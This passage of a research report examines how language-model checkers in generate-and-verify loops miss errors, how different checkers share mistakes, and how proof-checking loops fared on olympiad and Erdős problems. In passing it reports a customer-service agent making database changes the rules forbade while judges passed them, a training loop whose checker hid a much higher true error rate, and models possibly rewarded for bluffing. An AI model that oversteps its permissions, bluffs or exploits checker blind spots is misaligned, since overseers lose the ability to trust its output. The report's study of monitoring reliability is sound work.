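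Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with SPOT's 21.1%, a comparison that makes progress look faster than it was. The SPOT figure covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% in four runs. The newer test also used a more flexible grader, which accepted any description logically equivalent to the listed error. Jayaram and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for it. When they offered an earlier version of the tool to authors at two conferences, 56% and 65% of survey respondents rated its comments as mostly or entirely factual.

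The highest recall so far comes from CRED, a benchmark for economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and laws. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, needed a checker because their project had used AI to write 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, too many for people to review. They wrote a codebook that defines types of error, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects, and measured how often each checker found a known error of one of those types. By September 2026 they had tested 80 checker configurations. The main results come from papers with one planted error each.

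Recall, the share of known errors that a checker finds, was around 30% with the first reasoning models in early 2025. The best models reached about 83% by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July 2026. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year.

In the running example, a checker with 99% recall that still passed 90% of correct answers would let through 2 of the 200 wrong answers, cutting the delivered error rate from 20% to 0.3% in one check. The original checker, with α = 0.3, would need about four independent checks to reach that rate, and would withhold about a third of the correct answers instead of a tenth.

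Three of CRED's other results limit what can be concluded from the 99%. Recall drops when a paper contains more than one error, and a first draft may well contain several. This is a reason to check again after a repair, since an error the checker missed at first may be easier to find once the others are fixed. The checkers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to use in deciding when a human could skip a paper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% has no matching figure for false alarms.

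### A generator's own wrong answers

Rajput and colleagues tested OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini as a checker of natural errors. They gave 300 grade-school word problems from GSM8K to Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They then gave the checker each problem and the generator's full working, but not the answer key. The checker passed 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest generator and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter one. The rates for the three largest generators were too close to distinguish, so the rise seems to level off.

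Larger generators make fewer mistakes, but the number that pass the check doesn't always fall. Judging by the sample sizes, the smallest generator got roughly 170 of the 300 problems wrong and the larger ones about 70. About 20 of the smallest generator's wrong answers would then have passed the check, compared with about 40 from the 14-billion-parameter generator. The larger model would also give the user many more correct answers, but the check would improve its output much less.

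Seventy wrong answers in 300 is a lot for models of that size on grade-school problems, so the program that compared answers with the key may have marked some correct answers as wrong. A checker that rightly passed those answers would appear to have missed errors. This would inflate α most for the strongest generators, because they make the fewest real mistakes.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by using a language model to recover correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected. They found the same pattern on a much larger scale, with fifteen models each serving as both generator and checker on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured catch rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, to keep difficulty from distorting the comparison.

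In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Part of that drop may come from mistakes that Qwen models share, but nearly every checker's catch rate fell as generators got stronger. Wrong answers from weak generators often contained contradictions or other obvious mistakes, while those from strong generators tended to carry an early mistake consistently through a well-organised argument.

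Checkers had more trouble recognising correct answers to hard problems than to easy ones, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong answers. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results, and on hard problems their own solution was more likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in 39% of the false alarms on hard problems. A repair loop is therefore likely to send back more correct answers when the problems are hard, and a weak generator may replace them with wrong ones.

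A stronger checker helps most on problems of medium difficulty, where checking accuracy rose steadily with the checker's own ability to solve the problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%. This measure gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o's advantage as a checker over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the generators got stronger.

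Rajput and colleagues saw a larger benefit from stronger checkers, using a 7-billion-parameter generator on hard competition problems. Gpt-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, gpt-5-mini 9% and gpt-4.1 5%. The two better checkers could solve most of these problems themselves, and the generator was much weaker than either.

gpt-4.1 sent back 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a strong checker buys its low miss rate by rejecting too much. The rates imply a more favourable reading.

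| Of every 100 answers | Passed | Sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 | 37 |
| Correct | 52 | 9 |

A perfect checker would still have sent back 39, so most of the cost comes from the generator's errors. Only about 4% of the answers that passed were wrong. This is a very good result for an operator who mainly wants accurate answers, but a poor one for an operator who wants to save money by seldom calling an expensive model, which is the use Rajput and colleagues had in mind.

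### A training loop with a misleading error rate

Rajput and colleagues then tried to make the generator improve with each round. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B, answered GSM8K problems, and gpt-4o-mini checked the answers. A teacher model replaced the answers that failed. After each round, the researchers retrained the generator on these replacements so that it would make fewer of the mistakes the checker could detect.

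This loop, mentioned earlier, had an error rate near 3% by the checker's verdicts but 14% to 32% by the answer key. Without retraining, the true rate stayed near 13%, so training had made the generator worse, yet the checker's figure stayed flat in every round. None of the three teachers the researchers tried improved the generator. With continued training, the generator eventually got every answer wrong.

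Rajput and colleagues attribute the decline to training on the hardest problems, with solutions in an unfamiliar style, which broke the format of the generator's answers. Some of the gap between the two error rates may therefore come from formatting, since exact matching can count a correct number in the wrong format as an error. They also ran each setup only once, so changes in the error rate between rounds may be partly chance, but a gap of 11 to 29 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

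Even a loop that did improve its generator could leave many errors in place, because the errors its checker misses never enter the training data and so training doesn't target them. Rajput and colleagues simulated this with a simple classifier as the generator and a checker that passed everything in one fixed region. The true rate of delivered errors fell from 33% to 25% and then stopped falling because of the checker's blind spot, while the rate based on the checker's verdicts was below 5%. Four checkers with unrelated blind spots reduced the true rate to 14%. Auditing a random 40% of answers against the truth, and training on the errors this found, reduced it only to 22%.

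Random audits are more useful for measuring errors than for removing them. If an operator had labelled 100 delivered answers when the true error rate was 20%, about 20 would have been wrong, whereas the system's own figure implied three. A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish an error rate of 18% from one of 22%, but it would have shown that the system's figure was far too low.

### What 99% recall leaves open

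CRED's best checkers are at least a year newer than those of Rajput and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, so the older miss rates are partly out of date. A checker like Codex 5.6 Sol would probably catch most of the mistakes of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. As checkers improve, recall on a fixed set of planted errors can climb towards 100%. But generators have improved too, and an operator who upgrades the checker will often upgrade the generator as well. The new generator's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot, so the miss rate in a working loop depends on the gap in ability between the two models.

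If the checker also caught 99% of a generator's own mistakes, one check would leave an error rate of 0.3% in the running example. If it missed 55% of them, as gpt-4o-mini did with the 14-billion-parameter generator, the rate would be 13%.

Some recent tests on natural errors still show very high miss rates. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes for an airline and a shop. In 11 of them, the agent made a change to the database that the rules forbade. A language model judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what information it had, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have been made with whether one was. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the program's success shows that the errors were not inherently hard to detect. Rerunning the first judge would hardly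 have helped, because it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time.

High recall is also less useful if the checker rejects a lot of correct work. *HALLMARK* measured both recall and the rate of false rejections on a set of references, about half of them invented. The last two columns of the table apply those rates to the running example, in which 20% of answers are wrong.

| Checker | Invented references caught | Genuine references flagged | Delivered error rate | Yield |
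|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 12.1% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 2.7% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 6.9% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 1.6% | 42% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have almost the same recall, but DeepSeek withholds so many correct answers that its delivered error rate is more than twice as high. False alarms also become a bigger problem when errors are rare. If one reference in 100 were invented, about 6% of the references that Claude Opus 4.7 flagged would be invented, and a person would have to sort through the rest, which would be real.

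One system in *HALLMARK* did much better, catching 99.0% of invented references and flagging only 3.7% of genuine ones. It runs a rule-based program first and passes the uncertain cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed the program alongside the benchmark's list of error types, so they treat the result as an upper bound. CRED's 99% likewise applies only to the kinds of error in its codebook, which the paper doesn't claim is complete.

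A checker can also miss errors that leave no trace in the finished text. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and several US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). The article cites the study as evidence of the limits of checking only the final manuscript. A checker that never sees how the agents obtained their results may be unable to detect some of these defects, even if it finds every error visible on the page.

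The missing experiment would give the newest checkers wrong answers from the newest generators, with the answer key hidden, and count false alarms as well as misses. It is becoming harder to run because strong generators make few mistakes on questions with known answers, so errors in the key matter more. Suppose a generator gets 2 answers in 100 wrong, and the key mistakenly marks 2 correct answers as wrong too. Half of the 4 answers the checker is supposed to reject are then correct, so a perfect checker would appear to have a false-accept rate of 50%.

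## Experiments on whether different checkers miss the same errors

How much a second checker adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Software engineers faced this question in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing several versions of each one.

### Separately written programs that fail together

In *N-version programming*, several programmers write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Because of its cost, the method was long used mostly in safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models write programs cheaply.

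In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

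Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If each of the 27 had failed independently on 1% of inputs, which is more than any of them did, the chance of eight failing together on any of the million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

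The students had no need to copy each other to make the same mistakes, because they were all solving the same problem. In a questionnaire, they named surprisingly similar parts of it as the hardest. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this matters. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on a given input. If two programmers are a random draw from that population, the chance that both their programs fail on a random input is

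$$\operatorname{E}[\theta^2] = (\operatorname{E}[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the chance that two programs fail together if their failures are independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Suppose programs fail on one input in 1,000 on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on one input in a million. If instead all the failures fall on 1% of inputs, and each of those inputs causes a tenth of programs to fail, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Han's model of repeated checks has the same structure, with a wrong answer's chance of passing in place of θ.

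The formula assumes that both programmers come from one population. If they come from two groups that work differently, the chance that both fail is the average, over inputs, of the product of the two groups' θ values. This exceeds the value expected under independence only if inputs that are hard for one group tend to be hard for the other. Two checkers that work separately therefore fail independently only if the errors that are hard for one don't tend to be hard for the other.

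A checker can differ from the generator in the conversation it sees, the model it runs on, its evidence and tools, and its instructions. Few experiments change only one of these.

### Moving the answer to another conversation

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated the effect of the conversation. The experiment gives a model a question together with a wrong answer. In one version the wrong answer is part of the user's message, and in the other it is part of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Everything else is identical. Tsui measured how often the model still reached the correct answer and defined the self-correction blind spot as

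$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message and 21% of errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for errors in its own reply. The average blind spot for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

This figure compares two success rates on errors that Tsui inserted, so Han misreads it in citing it as the share of a model's own errors that survive self-checking. Tsui separately tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A new conversation therefore helps, but on this evidence it leaves about nine in ten of the generator's uncorrected errors in place. The inserted errors were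 easier to recover from, and some were as simple as a sum that was off by one.

Training seems to cause the gap. Typical training examples for ordinary chat models contain no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%, and reasoning models showed little or no gap even without it. Leading models now reason before they answer, so a fresh conversation may help them less than it helped the 14 models Tsui tested.

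The experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help* supports this. It uses 30 software files, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. It covers 900 review sessions, 90 for each of ten kinds of review. Reviews are scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct. Claude scored 27.1% in the session where it had written the work and 28.6% in a new session, which was not a significant difference. The new session also didn't lead Claude to different errors. Both kinds of review found 60% of the errors that either found, about the same overlap as between two reviews of the same kind. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a new session.

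### The same model as checker

A fresh conversation may fail to help because the model makes the same mistake again. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. All six judged each model's wrong answers in new conversations, without being told which model had written them. The analysis accounted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how easily its own errors are accepted.

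All six models were more likely to pass their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. Suppose the checker in the running example passes 30% of other models' wrong answers. It would pass 50% of its own at the low end of this range and 79% at the high end. The delivered error rate after one check would then rise from 7.7% to 12% or 18%, respectively.

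Favouritism towards a familiar name can't explain this, because the models didn't see any names. A shared misreading of the image probably explains much of it. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the same model to solve the question again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. A model's wrong answers also come mostly from questions it finds hard, where it is likely to misjudge answers.

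On average the models accepted 71% of wrong answers about medical images. In the same study, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general images. After five rounds in which the checker's verdict guided the generator, the loop had corrected at most 6% of the initially wrong answers. Between 67% and 96% of them, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had passed the check.

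Jin and colleagues then changed what the checker looked at but kept the same model. The model first solved the question again without seeing the proposed answer. If the two answers disagreed, it identified the smallest visible difference between them, such as which side of the body a finding is on. A fresh copy of the model then examined the image for that one detail without seeing either answer, and its observation decided the verdict. This overturned 23.9% of false acceptances and 12.1% of correct acceptances. Based on the case counts, the share of wrong answers among those accepted fell only from about 57% to 54%. A narrower question makes the check more selective, but a model that misreads an image can also misread the detail.

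### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a different model as the checker removes a model's bias towards its own errors, but the two models may still share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

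These figures imply a false-accept rate if the checker solves the question itself and compares answers, because it then passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Suppose the checker also gets half of the generator's missed questions wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared failures, the checker passes 30% of the generator's wrong answers, the rate in the running example. If the checker's wrong choices were random, it would pass 17%.

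Kim, Garg and colleagues also estimated what makes two models agree on wrong answers. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average models. The strongest models from different companies may therefore be less independent than they appear. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

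### Nine judges and two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned correlations of this kind into an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges that would give as much information as the panel. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, five judges would be equivalent to almost two independent votes, and an unlimited number to only 2.6.

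The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge reached 71.8% on this set and beat the panel on the other two sets, by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but an operator would need ground truth to know which judge is best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent.

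Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences, where the human majority is not clearly right. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. It was worth 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, which had fixed correct answers.

Using judges from different developers hardly reduced the correlation. It averaged 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.436 between judges from the same family, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

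The effective number describes how reliable the panel's average verdict is, not how many checks in a row a wrong answer must pass. Kohli's φ also covers every error a judge makes, while the error correlation ρ covers only verdicts on wrong answers. If ρ had the same value as φ, a second check in the running example would catch 43% of the errors the first missed, instead of 70%.

Shared errors also affect a loop that retries with a single checker. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), a small model answered each of about 25,000 mathematics questions eight times, and a rule-based program graded the answers. The program's errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight gradings equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was high for answers written as fractions, roots or intervals and close to zero for answers with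 units attached. A program that can't read a type of expression will probably misjudge the next attempt as well. Hard questions could produce the same pattern, and Xin did not separate the two causes.

### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of checkers do not determine how often the whole group misses the same error. Suppose three checkers each miss half of the 200 wrong answers in the running example, and any two of them both miss 50, as they would if each pair were independent. All three could still miss the same 50 answers, or there could be no answer that all three miss. If the three were fully independent, all of them would miss the same 25.

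Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general for three or more models and measures joint failures directly. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Its predictions were accurate for pairs of models but became steadily worse as the group grew. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same five, about three times as many as predicted.

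A system that only chooses among these models' answers, by voting or by sending each question to one of them, can't solve the problems that all of them get wrong. A repair loop can do better, because the generator may find a new answer after a checker's comment, and a checker may recognise a wrong answer to a problem it can't solve itself. The 5.2% figure is therefore not a strict limit on a generate-and-verify loop, but hundreds more opinions from similar models might still leave the same problems unsolved.

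With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also be grading errors, since problems that every model fails are where one would expect to find mistakes in the answer key or in the program that compares answers with it. The best single model in the test scored 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for 2026 models on these problems and another possible sign of grading errors.

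Whether models appear to share errors also depends on the form of the question. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had a panel of five models grade the free-form answers. All the models failed on the same 10. If 52 models guessed among four options, at least one would almost always be right. The absence of joint failures on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that models fail independently, especially in working loops, where most answers are free-form.

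### Mixed pairs of reviewers

Chen also tested whether combining models improves accuracy. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points below on an easier one, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. When Chen restricted the comparison to six models of similar accuracy, three answers from different models beat three from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. On mathematics, the gain from using different models was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

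*When Does a Second Model Help* tests models that review finished work, which is closer to a loop than voting, where each model must produce an answer. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%), with the same number of calls and the same instructions. The 95% interval for the gain is 7 to 22 percentage points.

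Much of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 documents with complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%. The difference is not statistically significant, so the experiment can't show that a mixed pair beats two reviews by GPT-5.4.

The two reviewers also tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, compared with about 24 if their detections had been independent. The correlation was 0.31, close to the 0.3 in Han's theoretical example. This is a single measurement on planted errors, but it suggests that a correlation of that size is realistic even for reviewers from different companies.

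Which reviewer did better depended on the task.

| F1 score | Claude, new session | GPT-5.4, with the original request |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 37.2% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 42.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 15.4% |

On tutorials, each of the six ways of using another company's model scored higher than any of the four ways of using Claude. On code, GPT-5.4 found slightly more errors than Claude but raised more false alarms. These comparisons used ten documents of each kind.

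Several features of the experiment could have inflated the benefit of the mixed pair. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by comparing their words with Korean descriptions. Because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, the program may have missed some correct findings. Claude's results also varied widely, with 56, 37 and 29 errors found in its three sets of reviews. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. Mixed pairs therefore had a fairly consistent advantage, but both headline figures come from the top of their ranges. GPT-5.4 also worked through a tool that could read files, and there is no record of which folder it had access to. It may have been able to read the list of planted errors, although none of its findings mentioned the list.

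### A more capable checker or a more different one

An operator who can afford a second checker may have to choose between a stronger model and one whose mistakes differ more from the first checker's. If the two checkers have false-accept rates α₁ and α₂ and a correlation ρ, a wrong answer passes both with probability

$$\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \rho\sqrt{\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)\,\alpha_2(1-\alpha_2)}.$$

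The first check in the running example leaves 60 of the 200 wrong answers. The table compares possible second checks.

| Second checker | Its false-accept rate | Correlation with the first | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, moderately correlated | 30% | 0.3 | 31 |
| Weaker, independent | 50% | 0 | 30 |
| Equally good, independent | 30% | 0 | 18 |
| Stronger, moderately correlated | 10% | 0.3 | 14 |
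| Stronger, as correlated as possible | 10% | 0.51 | 20 |

Independence helps little when the second checker is weak. In this example, a weak independent checker does no better than one that is as good as the first but misses many of the same errors. A strong second checker helps however much its mistakes overlap with the first checker's. If it passes only 20 of the 200 wrong answers, at most 20 can remain.

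In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a different company, scored 24.0%, while Claude scored 28.6% in a new session. In Kohli's panel, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were highly correlated with those of two other judges, raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points. Adding a checker can therefore make a panel less accurate, even if the checker comes from another developer.

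Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, so using the best available models as both generator and checker may make their errors more correlated while lowering both error rates. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in N-version programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

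If the generator is already the best model available, any other model used as the checker is likely to be weaker on at least some tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a judge that grades other models by comparing their answers with its own underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answer is wrong. In a loop, these grading mistakes become false alarms. The results on tutorials suggest that the operator could still use a weaker model to look for the specific kinds of error it detects well, but the operator would have to measure how well it detects them on the actual task.

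### Changing the instructions or the evidence

Changing a checker's instructions is the easiest way to make it different, but the evidence that this reduces shared errors is weak. Kohli reworded the task, reversed the order of the possible answers and added randomness to the judges' output. The panel was still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 independent votes each time. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that figure to 1.94, which means they shared more errors, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

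Another option is to withhold information from reviewers. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, reviewers who saw only the finished work, without the original request, scored 3.0 points higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.2 higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.2 lower with GPT-5.4. The paper doesn't test these differences for significance, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. There is a stronger reason to hide earlier verdicts, because the same author describes a pilot in which later reviewers could see earlier conclusions and simply confirmed them.

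Giving the checker new evidence can make a larger difference, because it no longer has to solve the same problem in the same way. The simple program that outperformed the language model judges in Im's customer-service test was generally far less capable than they were, but it checked the relevant fact directly. Such a check works only where someone can state precisely what a correct result must satisfy. A program that checks formal proofs meets this condition for each step of an argument, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one the user meant.

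## Loops that write and check mathematical proofs

Mathematicians write nearly all their proofs in ordinary language, which proof-checking software can't check directly, so most loops that produce such proofs use a language model as the checker. One invalid step can undo a proof dozens of pages long. Since 2025, several groups have built these loops, first for school competitions and then for open research problems, and mathematicians have graded many of the results.

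### Five passes to accept an olympiad solution

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a six-step loop for solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems that require full written proofs. The same model writes and checks the proofs, with different instructions for each role.

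1. The generator writes a first solution. Its instructions put rigour above reaching an answer, and tell it to present a partial result if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The generator reviews its solution and tries to improve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning per request and almost always used them up in the first step, so the second mainly gives it more room to think.
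3. The checker goes through the solution line by line and writes an error report. It separates critical errors, which break the logic, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. After a gap it assumes the conclusion and reads on, while after a critical error it skips everything that depends on the error.
4. The model can review the report and delete complaints that it considers mistaken. This step is optional.
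5. The generator corrects the solution, and the loop returns to step 3. If the generator disagrees with a complaint, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes five checks out of five, and gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

Huang and Yang tested the loop on the 2025 olympiad with three models. The scores without the loop come from MathArena, a separate evaluation in which each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose the best one for human graders to score.

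| Model | Without the loop (best of 32) | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The improvement is large, but the two columns are not strictly comparable. The scores without the loop are not multiples of one-sixth, so they must include partial credit or average several runs. (Huang and Yang give the loop's score as 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%.) Huang and Yang also ran the whole loop repeatedly in search of a correct solution, which may have taken far more computation than 32 single attempts. MathArena's own test of the loop is firmer evidence. On a 2025 contest for university students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the loop, which moved it from 92nd place to third in a ranking against 434 human contestants. Neither comparison separates the effect of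 checking from the effect of the extra reasoning in step 2.

The loop sends a solution back after one bad report but accepts it only after five clean ones, because accepting a flawed solution does more harm than rejecting a correct one. If the checker rejects a correct solution, the generator can clarify it and submit it again, so the loop loses only time. But once the checker accepts a flawed one, the loop ends and nobody looks for the flaw again.

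All five checks use the same model and instructions, so they may miss the same errors. Huang and Yang also set Gemini and Grok to produce answers with little randomness, which makes repeated checks more alike. Each revision gives a flawed solution another chance to pass. Even if the checks were independent and each wrongly accepted 30% of flawed solutions, as in the running example, there would be a 7% chance that at least one of 30 successive flawed versions passed all five. Huang and Yang's impression from long use is that the checker seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed, but they did not measure the miss rate.

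### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Proofs for research problems are harder to check than proofs for olympiad problems because they are longer and depend on a large specialist literature. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a system that Google DeepMind built for research problems. One agent generates a solution, a second checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the loop reaches its limit. If the loop reaches its limit first, Aletheia usually reports that it has found no solution.

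Google's researchers separated checking from generating because the underlying model could recognise flaws in a finished solution that it had overlooked while writing it. They suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing when it doesn't know the answer, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. Their tests compare Aletheia as a whole with Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, so they don't isolate the effect of the separate checker.

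Aletheia answered 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems, and its answers scored 96%. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in return for higher accuracy, because checking a wrong proof takes so much of an expert's time.

The same loop did far worse on open problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 Google ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how human mathematicians judged the answers that Aletheia's checker had approved.

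| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia returned no answer it considered potentially correct | 488 |
| Approved, but the graders could not classify it | 12 |
| Approved, but fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Approved and valid, but for a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Approved and valid for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 200 approved answers that the mathematicians could classify, 68.5% were flawed. The error rate rises to 93.5% if answers to the wrong question also count as errors.

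The error rate among delivered answers was so high mainly because few of the answers were right to begin with. The checker need not have passed an unusually large share of wrong answers. If none of the 488 withheld answers was right, Aletheia failed to find a valid proof for 625 problems and delivered a flawed one for 137 of them, or 22%. That is below the 30% in the running example, even though it covers a series of attempts at each problem instead of a single check.

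The 50 answers to unintended questions had valid proofs, so a checker that looked only for faulty steps would have had no reason to reject them. In most cases the wording was ambiguous. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but Aletheia did not receive them, so it confused different established meanings of the same technical term. It also tended to choose whichever reading made the problem easiest. A different model as the checker might not have helped, because it would have received the same incomplete statement. An operator can reduce such errors by giving the checker the definitions.

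Most of the 13 successes were not new. Aletheia found existing solutions in the literature for five problems, and its own proofs for four that others had already solved. The other four solutions appeared to be new, at least in part, but none was substantial enough for a research paper. An earlier count, made before the mathematicians had finished searching the literature, put the number of new solutions at nine.

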